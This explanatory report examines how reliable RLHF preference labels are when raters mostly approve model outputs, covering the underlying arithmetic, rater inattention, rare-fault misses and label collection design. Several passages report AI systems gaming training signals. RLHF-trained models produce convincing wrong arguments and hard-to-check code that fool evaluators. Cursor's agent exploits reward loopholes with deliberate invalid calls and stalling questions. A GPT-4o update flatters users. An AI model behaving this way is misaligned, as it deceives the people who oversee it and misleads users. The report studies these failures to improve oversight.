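# Reliability of Human Preference Labels When Raters Mostly Accept Model Outputs

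## What a preference label records and what an acceptance leaves unknown

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as an exact rule, such as whether an answer is clear, useful or tactful. The people who judge the outputs, called raters, may be paid annotators or ordinary users. A preference label records one judgement, either that one output is better than another or that a single output is acceptable. Developers use many such labels to build a reward model, which scores outputs, and then train the original model to produce outputs with high scores.

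Preference labeling depends on raters examining the outputs they judge. When a model is good, most of its outputs deserve approval, so a rater who approves everything without reading it is hard to distinguish from one who reads everything and finds little wrong. A developer whose labels include very few rejections has to work out which kind of rater produced them, because a reward model can be trained on labels from either.

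### From judgement to training signal

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps. Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions. They then collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. To collect the labels, they sample two or more outputs for the same prompt, preferably from the model in training or a closely related one, and show them to raters. People find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, which is a large part of why the method works. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds that when several raters judge the same output, someone has to merge their verdicts, for instance by majority vote.

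In the final step, the language model, now called the policy, generates new outputs and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. No person needs to look at these outputs, so a label can influence the policy far beyond the few texts the rater saw. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which still depends on the labels but adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

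Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Each output has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers output a to output b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives one half, and a large positive gap gives a value close to 1. For every label, developers compute a log loss,

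loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and adjust the reward model to make the average loss small. Suppose the reward model currently gives a score of 2 to output a and 1 to output b. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers a is 0.73. If the rater did choose a, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the rater chose b, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the gap the other way. With four raters, three of whom choose a, the average loss for this pair is lowest at a gap of log 3, about 1.10, where the predicted probability is exactly 0.75. The fitted scores reproduce the proportions in the labels, and whether the raters read the outputs does not enter the calculation.

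Adding ten points to every score would leave every probability unchanged, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Comparisons therefore don't show whether an output meets an absolute standard, and a sound comparison label can favor a defective output. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any global sense, only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

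### What accepting means for each kind of label

In a pairwise comparison, raters usually answer on a scale, for example five points from "A much better" to "B much better", and developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary choice before training. A label from a rater who did not check the outputs looks like any other. Although there is no accept button, raters can accept in two ways. Some interfaces display a suggested verdict, often from another AI model, and the rater confirms it. Where there is no suggestion, the rater picks the output that looks better, perhaps because it is longer, more neatly formatted or opens well, without checking the content.

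*Bias in the Loop* (2025) examined a task related to preference labelling, in which raters reviewed AI-suggested labels for tables of emissions data. Raters with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate overall because they corrected more of the AI's errors. More than half of the raters did not answer the attitude survey, so the finding covers only those who chose to respond. It is still a reason to expect that raters will differ considerably in how closely they check the same suggestion.

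A rater giving accept/reject labels approves or turns down a single output, and may click before judging it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) followed 21 programmers using the code-completion tool Copilot. Straight after the session, it asked them to label a recording with what they had been doing at each moment. Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion to see it with syntax highlighting, or to let the tool finish a longer piece of code, and put off reviewing it. The probability that they edited a suggestion accepted in this way was 53%, against 18% for suggestions they had verified beforehand. The sample was small and the tool is now old, but the timing problem is general, because a log that stores only the moment of acceptance records a postponed judgement as a favourable one.

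Edits seem to offer richer information. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) show that a single edit supplies three kinds of training signal: a comparison in which the edited text is preferable to the original, an example to imitate (the edited text), and a cost to minimise (the amount of editing). They assume that edits are of reasonable quality because users have a stake in the result. They treat acceptance as an "empty edit", which leaves the output unchanged and has zero cost.

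When a user accepts an output without editing it, the effect on training depends on how the developer uses edits. If the developer trains on comparisons between the original and edited text, the output has no effect because the two texts are identical. If the developer trains the policy to imitate the edited text, the unchanged output becomes a target, including its faults. If the developer penalizes edits, the output receives the lowest possible penalty. The first method therefore ignores an unedited output that the user never read, while the other two count it as a full success. Users' stake in the result protects only against faults they notice.

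Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are the cheapest of these tools for collecting preferences. The training method in *KTO* (2024) works directly on single outputs marked good or bad. The rationale is that such data are more abundant and faster to collect than comparisons, so volume might make up for weaker information. The information is weaker partly because, as *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes, a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators, which makes the totals ambiguous. One user may mean that the answer was correct and another that it was friendly. Many users click nothing, and a developer who treats silence as approval also counts these users as accepting the output.

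Ratings place an output on a scale. In Lambert's five-point example, 3 means acceptable but nothing special, and 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful. Accepting an output means giving it a score at or above the developer's cut-off. A rater who does not check the outputs can give them all a 4. Developers who want comparisons can pair the highest-rated output for a prompt with a lower-rated one, but they get no pairs if every output has the same score. They can then see that information is missing, which they could not see if the rater had been forced to choose between two unread outputs.

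### Agreement, consistency and correctness

People who call labels "reliable" may mean any of three things. Agreement is how often different raters give the same item the same label, consistency is how often one rater repeats a label later, and correctness is how often the label is right. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for researchers who code texts, calls these replicability, stability and accuracy, respectively. He ranks accuracy as the strongest evidence and stability as the weakest. But accuracy requires a trusted standard to compare against, and such standards are rare, so he recommends measuring replicability in practice. He requires raters to work independently from the same written instructions and not to settle doubtful cases by discussion, which raises agreement without making the data more reproducible.

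Raters may agree more when they see the same AI suggestion. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of people labelling ambiguous video with AI pre-annotations, separates two explanations for higher agreement. The suggestions may have removed arbitrary differences, such as where exactly a segment begins, or erased meaningful differences in judgement. Readers can't tell which happened from the agreement figure alone.

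Raters are probably less consistent than many users of preference data expect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Judgements of "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers kept only the "much better" ones for testing models. In *Position* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues examined PRISM, an existing dataset of human ratings on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated, and in 136 of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a routine greeting, at 10, 50 and 100. This rater probably had no preference about the greeting for a label to record.

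A rater's labels can be consistent and still not measure what the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer means something else, such as emotional support. That rater would pass any test of repetition because they apply the same unintended meaning each time.

When an item has a right answer and two raters give it opposite labels, one of them is wrong, so a pair who disagree on 30% of such items must have an average error rate of at least 15%. Agreement sets no upper limit on error. Two raters who accept every output in a batch where one in five is defective will always agree with each other, and would give the same labels again next week. They label 80% of the outputs correctly but miss every defective one. Kappa and related statistics correct agreement for chance, which changes the figure for such a pair,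 but they do not measure correctness either.

### Whose standard the rater applies

Correctness presupposes a standard, and developers often leave open whose standard it is. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters may have.

Raters who serve as an extension of the designers apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide. OpenAI researchers described their work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, in these terms. They screened applicants for rating work by agreement with the researchers' own labels, using 75% as a soft threshold. A reliable rater in this role reproduces the designers' verdicts. The designers can test this with items they have labelled themselves, and may overrule the rater whenever they disagree.

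Raters may supply evidence about something the designers do not already know. If the subject is a fact, such as whether a statement is true, reliability means accuracy, expertise matters, and agreement between independent raters is a good sign. If the subject is what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a joke offensive, the raters need to represent that community. A split among them may accurately reflect a split in the community, and a developer who removes the dissenters makes the data worse.

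The third role is authority. A representative group of raters acts as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", and its verdict binds the developers, even when they disagree, because of who the raters are. Reliability here depends on how the raters were chosen and whether they used their judgement at all, so neither the designers' own labels nor high agreement is a suitable test.

Instructions seldom tell raters which role they have. Coyne cites the InstructGPT instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves raters to guess whether to apply company policy, community norms or their own views. He suggests that such vagueness may partly explain the low agreement that many projects report. The vagueness also makes a missed fault harder to define. If raters are extending the designers' judgement, a defective output is one the designers would reject. If they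 are answering a factual question, it is one that contains an error. If the raters themselves are the authority, there is no outside standard, and the nearest substitute is an output they would have rejected had they read it carefully. Approving an output without reading it is a failure in all three roles, but a developer can count such failures only after deciding which standard applies.

### One acceptance rate, many defect rates

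Once there is a standard, four quantities describe a batch of accept/reject labels. The defect rate q is the share of outputs with a fault that a careful rater should reject. The catch rate h is the share of those defective outputs that the raters reject, and the false rejection rate f is the share of sound outputs that they reject. The acceptance rate A is the share of all outputs that they approve unchanged.

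Approvals come from two sources. Sound outputs make up a share 1 − q of the batch, and raters approve 1 − f of them. Defective outputs make up the share q, and raters approve 1 − h of them. Adding the two gives

A = (1 − q)(1 − f) + q(1 − h).

Assume for simplicity that raters never reject a sound output, so that f = 0. The formula shrinks to A = 1 − qh, and the acceptance rate depends only on the product of the defect rate and the catch rate. Two very different batches of 1,000 outputs can then have the same acceptance rate:

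| | Few defects, full checking | Many defects, little checking |
|---|---|---|
| Defect rate q | 3% | 20% |
| Catch rate h | 100% | 15% |
| Defective outputs | 30 | 200 |
| Defective outputs rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Outputs accepted | 970 | 970 |
| Defective outputs among those accepted | 0 | 170 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are defective | 0% | 17.5% |

Both batches have A = 97%. Users of the coding agent Claude Code happen to approve the same share of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company takes a rate this high as a sign that users click reflexively, even though most of the prompts are probably safe.

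The two columns are only two of the possible cases. With f = 0 and A = 97%, the defect rate can be anything from 3% upwards if the catch rate is low enough, and the defective share of the accepted outputs can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If raters also reject some sound outputs, the defect rate could even be below 3%, because the rejected outputs may all have been sound. A rater who rejects 3% of outputs at random, without reading any, has h = f = 3%, so A is 97% whatever the defect rate is.

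The same arithmetic applies to comparisons in which raters confirm or overturn a suggested verdict. Here a defective item is a wrong verdict, and the flip rate ε is the share of comparison labels that name the wrong output as better. Raters produce a wrong label when they confirm a wrong verdict or overturn a right one, so ε = q(1 − h) + (1 − q)f. With the figures in the table, the flip rate is zero under full checking and 17% under little checking, though raters accept 97% of the suggestions in both cases.

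The formula has three unknowns, and the approval log gives only one number. More labels from the same raters make that number more precise but don't resolve the ambiguity, so someone has to learn the defect rate or the catch rate another way. Tracking the acceptance rate over time doesn't help either. A rise from 90% to 97% could mean that the defect rate fell from 10% to 3% while raters caught every fault, or that the defect rate stayed at 10% while the catch rate fell from 100% to 30%.

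## Whether raters check less as models improve

When a developer replaces a model with a better one, the defect rate falls. The catch rate may fall too, and an approval log does not show why. Raters who have seen many good outputs may stop reading them. Those who still read may miss faults because faults have become rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The remaining faults may also be harder to see, so raters who work as carefully as before catch a smaller share of them.

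Anyone collecting labels needs to know whether raters accept bad outputs because they didn't check them or because they checked and missed the errors, since the two problems need different remedies. Most of the evidence comes from people supervising coding agents, searching images or judging quiz answers, and only some of it applies to preference labels.

### Approving without looking

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts for individual commands, but Anthropic reported in August 2026 that they rejected 39% of plans for longer pieces of work. Users evidently do turn things down when they engage with the question. However, the gap is an imperfect measure of inattention, because most commands are routine and a plan gives users more to object to. They may reject a sound plan simply because they want something else.

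Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The rise from 93% to 97% does not show that the fatigue got worse, since the models, users and mix of prompts may all have changed.

Anthropic measured the catch rate directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

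With so many testers, sampling error on the overall figure is only about two percentage points either way. A larger doubt is whether the figure applies outside the test. People who click through permission prompts are trying to get on with another task, whereas a paid annotator's task is to judge. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The decline within sessions is even weaker evidence, because Anthropic does not say that it randomised session length or the position of the dangerous prompt. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so the group that had already answered 50 or more may have contained more fast clickers from the start. Anthropic was also justifying its upcoming switch from manual approval to an automated classifier as the default. The classifier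 blocked 89% of the same commands.

The formula A = 1 − qh gives another reason not to apply the testers' 13.6% catch rate to ordinary use. With A = 97% and h = 13.6%, the defect rate q would have to be about 22%, so more than a fifth of everyday commands would have deserved refusal. Anthropic believes that most are safe. Either real users catch more than the testers did, or they often refuse sound commands, which would put f well above zero.

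The 97% also excludes every command that users had set to run without their approval. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts. If a developer logs these commands as accepted, the data will include judgements that no user made.

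Experienced users rely on automatic approval more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that they stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but not every interruption means the user caught a fault. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). The comparison is also between people with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750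 sessions are the ones who liked the tool enough to stay. Even so, experienced users may express much of their judgement through interruptions, which labels collected from approvals alone would miss.

Conversations with chatbots show a smaller difference in checking, related to the kind of output. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used Claude to classify what users did in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of these, Claude produced an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool. Users gave more direction in those conversations, and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Polished work may discourage scrutiny. Alternatively,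 facts may matter less when someone is designing a web page, or users may have tested the artifact outside the conversation. The finding is a correlation between the type of conversation and what users did, so it does not show that users check less over time.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a study by Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, which found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of Claude conversations and usually adapted the output rather than using it verbatim. This is some evidence that people don't simply accept model outputs, since reworking a text requires engaging with it. But people can rework a text without checking it, and the lab found that they vary in how well they understand what Claude produces.

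Interviews suggest why attention fades. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted output without evaluating it carefully. One described checking the work at first, then leaving it alone after concluding that the system was doing well. Others kept replying "yes", "no" or "fix this" until the result ran, without evaluating anything. Some knew they were not checking carefully, while others realised it only afterwards. One of the latter began verifying things again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. All of these people would appear active in a log of prompts and clicks.

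Researchers call the broader tendency automation bias, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define in the *International AI Safety Report* as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. They cite *Bias in the Loop*, a randomised annotation experiment on emissions tables, in which the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. An interface that makes approval easier than correction can therefore lower the catch rate even if the model never improves. Bengio and colleagues also report that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later.

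### Missing rare faults

Raters can also miss faults while looking straight at them. In the original experiments on the low-prevalence effect, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in artificial baggage scans. When the researchers cut the share of scans containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and transportation security officers show the effect too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss at least 40% of targets when at most 10% of images contain one. Drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

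Psychologists already knew that people miss rare signals during long watches, but the signals in those experiments appeared only briefly. Cancers are also rare in North American breast screening, which finds only three or four per 1,000 women, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on. A rater's position is similar because the output stays on the screen.

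Part of the explanation is a shift in how much evidence people demand before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, examine such shifts in a meta-analysis. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of decisions like this, shows how large they can be. Suppose that each output leaves the rater with some degree of suspicion. For sound outputs, suspicion follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For defective outputs the curve has the same shape but a mean of 2. The rater rejects anything above a cut-off. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting are equally bad, the cut-off that produces the fewest mistakes is

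cut-off = 1 + ½ · ln((1 − q) / q).

As the defect rate falls, the cut-off rises, and the rater rejects less of everything:

| Defect rate q | Cut-off | Catch rate h | False rejection rate f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 20% | 1.69 | 62% | 5% |
| 5% | 2.47 | 32% | 0.7% |

This rater is equally good at telling sound outputs from defective ones in every row and gives each output the same attention. The catch rate falls from 84% to 32% only because the rater raises the cut-off for flagging an output, as suspicions are more often false alarms when faults are rare. At a defect rate of 5%, the higher cut-off reduces the rater's total mistakes from 16% of outputs to about 4%. The rater is trying to be right as often as possible, whereas a developer may want to hear about every fault.

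Attention also matters. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials and tracked how often their minds wandered. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, missing a rare fault is not very different from not looking, because a rater can have the output open while thinking about something else. Habit may also contribute. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who keep pressing the button for "absent" sometimes press it too soon.

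Telling people to slow down does not solve the problem. *Individual differences* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback raised detection, and they also produced more false alarms.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI outputs. Finding a flaw in an argument takes more than spotting a shape, and the defect rates that matter to label collectors are often well above 1%. The type of label also matters. In an ordinary pairwise comparison with randomised positions, the better output is on the left about half the time, so neither answer is rare. "Reject" is rare when raters accept or reject single outputs, or confirm suggested verdicts that are usually right. The Claude Code experiment is the nearest recent test on AI output, since each tester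 encountered one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. But it had no comparison group for whom dangerous commands were common, so it cannot separate the effect of rarity from the effects of fatigue or indifference.

### Faults that are harder to see

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong outputs more convincing. It used two tasks with known right answers. In QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model wrote a program and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers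 and 10 students who knew Python, and paid them more for correct verdicts.

After RLHF, evaluators approved more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that people approve and so equals 1 − h, rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 points on APPS. In terms of the catch rate:

| Task and training signal | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after RLHF |
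|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| QuALITY, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| APPS, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

This is good evidence that the faults became harder to find, rather than that raters checked less carefully. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the defect rate cannot explain the result. Evaluators also used the full three minutes on QuALITY in both conditions, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

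Training had changed the arguments and programs themselves. The trained question-answering model invented more persuasive evidence and stuck to one line of argument, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained coding model wrote programs that were hard to follow, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own. Its faulty programs often passed all of these tests, while the untrained model's faulty programs typically failed the first one.

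The experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and strict time limits. On APPS, the reward came from simple tests chosen to imitate how evaluators work, because the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so not every improvement hides faults. Developers who train on checkable results have less reason to expect hidden faults than those who train on approval.

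More recent work supports the part of the finding that careful people miss well-hidden faults, but it did not test whether RLHF creates them. In the main experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 participants completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the available checks, or code whose defect caused a visible failure. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it. Neither their confidence nor their checking was a reliable sign that they had examined the code properly.

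*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a much smaller study, had three evaluators judge chatbot answers over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers. The researchers changed the questions and the rating forms between rounds, so it is unclear whether the answers, the forms or tiredness caused this shift.

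### Defending a choice one did not make

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives reason to doubt that developers can tell careful raters from careless ones by asking them to explain their choices. The study used choice blindness, a method from psychology in which researchers secretly switch what a person chose and see whether the person notices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. After half of the choices, they saw a new page with a single response labeled as their selection and were asked to justify choosing it. Four times per person, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

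Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Justifications written after unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write.

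The result does not show that the original choices were wrong. Wu switched the responses after the participant had chosen, and an ordinary labelling system would have stored that first choice. Participants also had no fair chance to compare again, because the page neither repeated the other response nor said whether the chosen one had been A or B. Some may have noticed the switch without saying so. Only an explicit statement that the response was not the selected one counted as detection, yet some justifications described the response the participant had originally chosen. In total, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switch at some point.

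Many of the choices may also have been too weak to remember. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. This fits either careless reading or pairs with little to choose between them, and the experiment cannot say which. Its clearest lesson concerns confirmation. When a system presents a verdict as already settled, even as the rater's own, the rater's agreement and a fluent explanation are weak evidence that anyone compared the outputs. Wu did not vary the quality of the responses, so the study says nothing about whether raters become less attentive as models improve. (The paper's other experiments test AI judges and reward models trained on deliberately swapped labels.)

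### When checking less is reasonable

A falling catch rate need not mean that raters are doing anything wrong. Checking takes time, and the time buys less when there are fewer faults to find. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much checking is worthwhile. A worker spends V minutes checking a draft that is defective with probability q. If there is a defect, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it in time is

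h = 1 − e^(−V/κ).

A defect costs R minutes to repair if the worker finds it and c minutes to deal with later if not. Another minute of checking pays for itself as long as it lowers the expected cost of defects by more than a minute. That stops being true when

q(1 − h) = κ / (c − R).

The left side is the share of all drafts that contain a defect the worker misses. The right side, which Lijo writes as q†, depends only on the costs and on how hard defects are to find. If the defect rate q is below q†, the worker should not check. If q is above q†, the best checking time is κ · ln(q/q†), which keeps the share of drafts with a missed defect at q† however good the model is.

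In Lijo's example, finding a defect takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and missing it loses 600, so q† is about 0.85%. At a defect rate of 20%, the worker should check for nearly 16 minutes and will catch 96% of the defects. At 5%, the worker should check for 9 minutes and will catch 83%. The catch rate falls even though the worker is neither lazy nor too trusting, and the share of drafts with a missed defect stays at 0.85%.

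Some of what people do fits this account. Users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked important work more than work with little at stake. People also intervened less when they had less to correct. Anthropic reports that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Other behaviour fits less well. Agents using Anthropic's public programming interface had some human involvement in 87% of their actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% of their actions on highly complex tasks, where errors are presumably more likely. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many of them. That may well be true, but it would mean that people decide what to check partly by convenience and not only by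 need.

The argument for checking less also depends on the worker knowing the defect rate. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes the model errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed defects are counted. Lijo tested this prediction only on an AI reviewer, which checked far fewer figures when told that errors were ten times rarer than they were. To be 95% confident that the defect rate is below 0.85%, a worker would have to check 352 drafts and find no defects, and users who gradually start approving everything have rarely done anything like that.

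Even a well-informed user deciding how carefully to check an answer considers only how errors affect them. Someone who asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe and accepts a slightly muddled answer may lose a minute. But that acceptance may also enter a training set as evidence that muddled recipes are good, and the user has no reason to take that harm into account. A developer who depends on ordinary users for labels therefore relies on checks that those users may sensibly skip.

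### Better outputs and fewer informative labels

The two interests can pull apart even while the product improves. Suppose a developer replaces a model with a better one and the defect rate falls from 20% to 5%. Over the same period the catch rate falls from 60% to 15%. Raters never reject a sound output, so f = 0. For every 1,000 outputs:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Defective outputs | 200 | 50 |
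| Defective outputs rejected | 120 | 7.5 |
| Defective outputs accepted | 80 | 42.5 |
| Outputs accepted | 880 | 992.5 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are defective | 9.1% | 4.3% |

Users are better off with the newer model because an accepted output is less than half as likely to be defective. But correct rejections fell from 120 to 7.5 per 1,000 outputs, so the developer now needs labels on 16,000 outputs to collect 120 of them. Raters caught 60% of the older model's defects but catch only 15% of the newer model's. If the catch rate had stayed at 60%, there would have been 30 correct rejections per 1,000 outputs, and only 2.1% of accepted outputs would have been defective.

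Checking less may be sensible from the raters' point of view. In Lijo's model, a worker who was right to let defects through in 8% of the older model's drafts (20% × 40%) should not check the newer model's drafts at all, because fewer than 8% of them have defects.

A lower catch rate for the newer model does not prove that raters checked less, because its defects may be harder to spot. Suppose that 150 of the older model's 200 defects were obvious and 50 were subtle, and that raters caught 75% of the obvious ones and 15% of the subtle ones. They would have rejected 112.5 + 7.5 = 120 defective outputs, or 60%. If the newer model makes only the 50 subtle mistakes, raters who check just as carefully would reject 7.5 of them, and the catch rate would fall to 15%.

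A study that followed the same preference raters, under the same instructions, across several generations of a model could separate these explanations, but none has been done. If researchers planted the same kinds of known error at a constant rate in each generation's outputs and raters caught fewer of them over time, that would suggest the raters were checking less, rather than that the errors had become subtler. Varying the rate for some raters would show how much the rarity of errors affects detection, and recording whether raters opened and read each output would help identify those who had stopped checking. Bengio and colleagues note that there is little longitudinal research of any kind on sustained use of AI. The claim that preference raters check less as models improve rests on single sessions, comparisons between different people, and tasks that only resemble labelling.

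## Collecting labels so that accepting is not the easiest answer

A developer can reduce missed faults without knowing exactly why raters miss them. If approving an output takes one click and rejecting it also requires an explanation and a correction, raters in a hurry will approve. The developer decides where the labels come from, what raters see before they answer, how much work each answer takes, who the raters are and what help they get. Researchers have tested some of these choices, mostly on fact-checking and data-entry tasks, and several of the measured effects are small or depend on how often the AI is wrong.

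### Paid comparisons and product signals

Paid raters follow written instructions to answer the developer's questions about outputs the developer sampled. Product signals come from what users do anyway, such as accepting a code suggestion or clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These signals are cheap and plentiful, but a user may accept a suggestion just to get on with their work.

The code editor Cursor trains on such clicks directly. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the keypress becomes a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

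0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so showing it pays only when p is above 25%. A policy gradient algorithm then makes actions with positive rewards more likely and actions with negative rewards less likely. The algorithm needs clicks on the current model's own suggestions, so Cursor releases the updated model to users and collects a new round, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. No reward model stands between the user and the training. (The real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.)

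The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before. The model had mainly stopped showing suggestions that users would have rejected. This is an improvement for programmers, but it also shows that the acceptance rate can rise substantially while the number of accepted suggestions stays about the same.

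When users accept suggestions without checking them, they catch fewer defects, and the simplified reward distinguishes less between defective and sound suggestions. If users catch a defective suggestion with probability h, showing one earns 0.75 − h on average, while a sound suggestion that users always accept earns 0.75. At a catch rate of 15%, a defective suggestion still earns 0.60. Showing a defective suggestion earns more than showing nothing unless users catch at least three in four.

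Waiting longer before recording a verdict gives users time to find faults. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training Cursor's coding agent, Composer, with rewards that draw on users' later responses. Two of the measures they used to judge the result improved. After training, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often.

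These rewards had loopholes too. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. The agent then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, the agent began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it was not penalized for code it had not written, and Cursor changed the reward again. A rule for excluding examples can therefore influence training as much as a label does.

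Thumbs ratings contributed to a better-known failure. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

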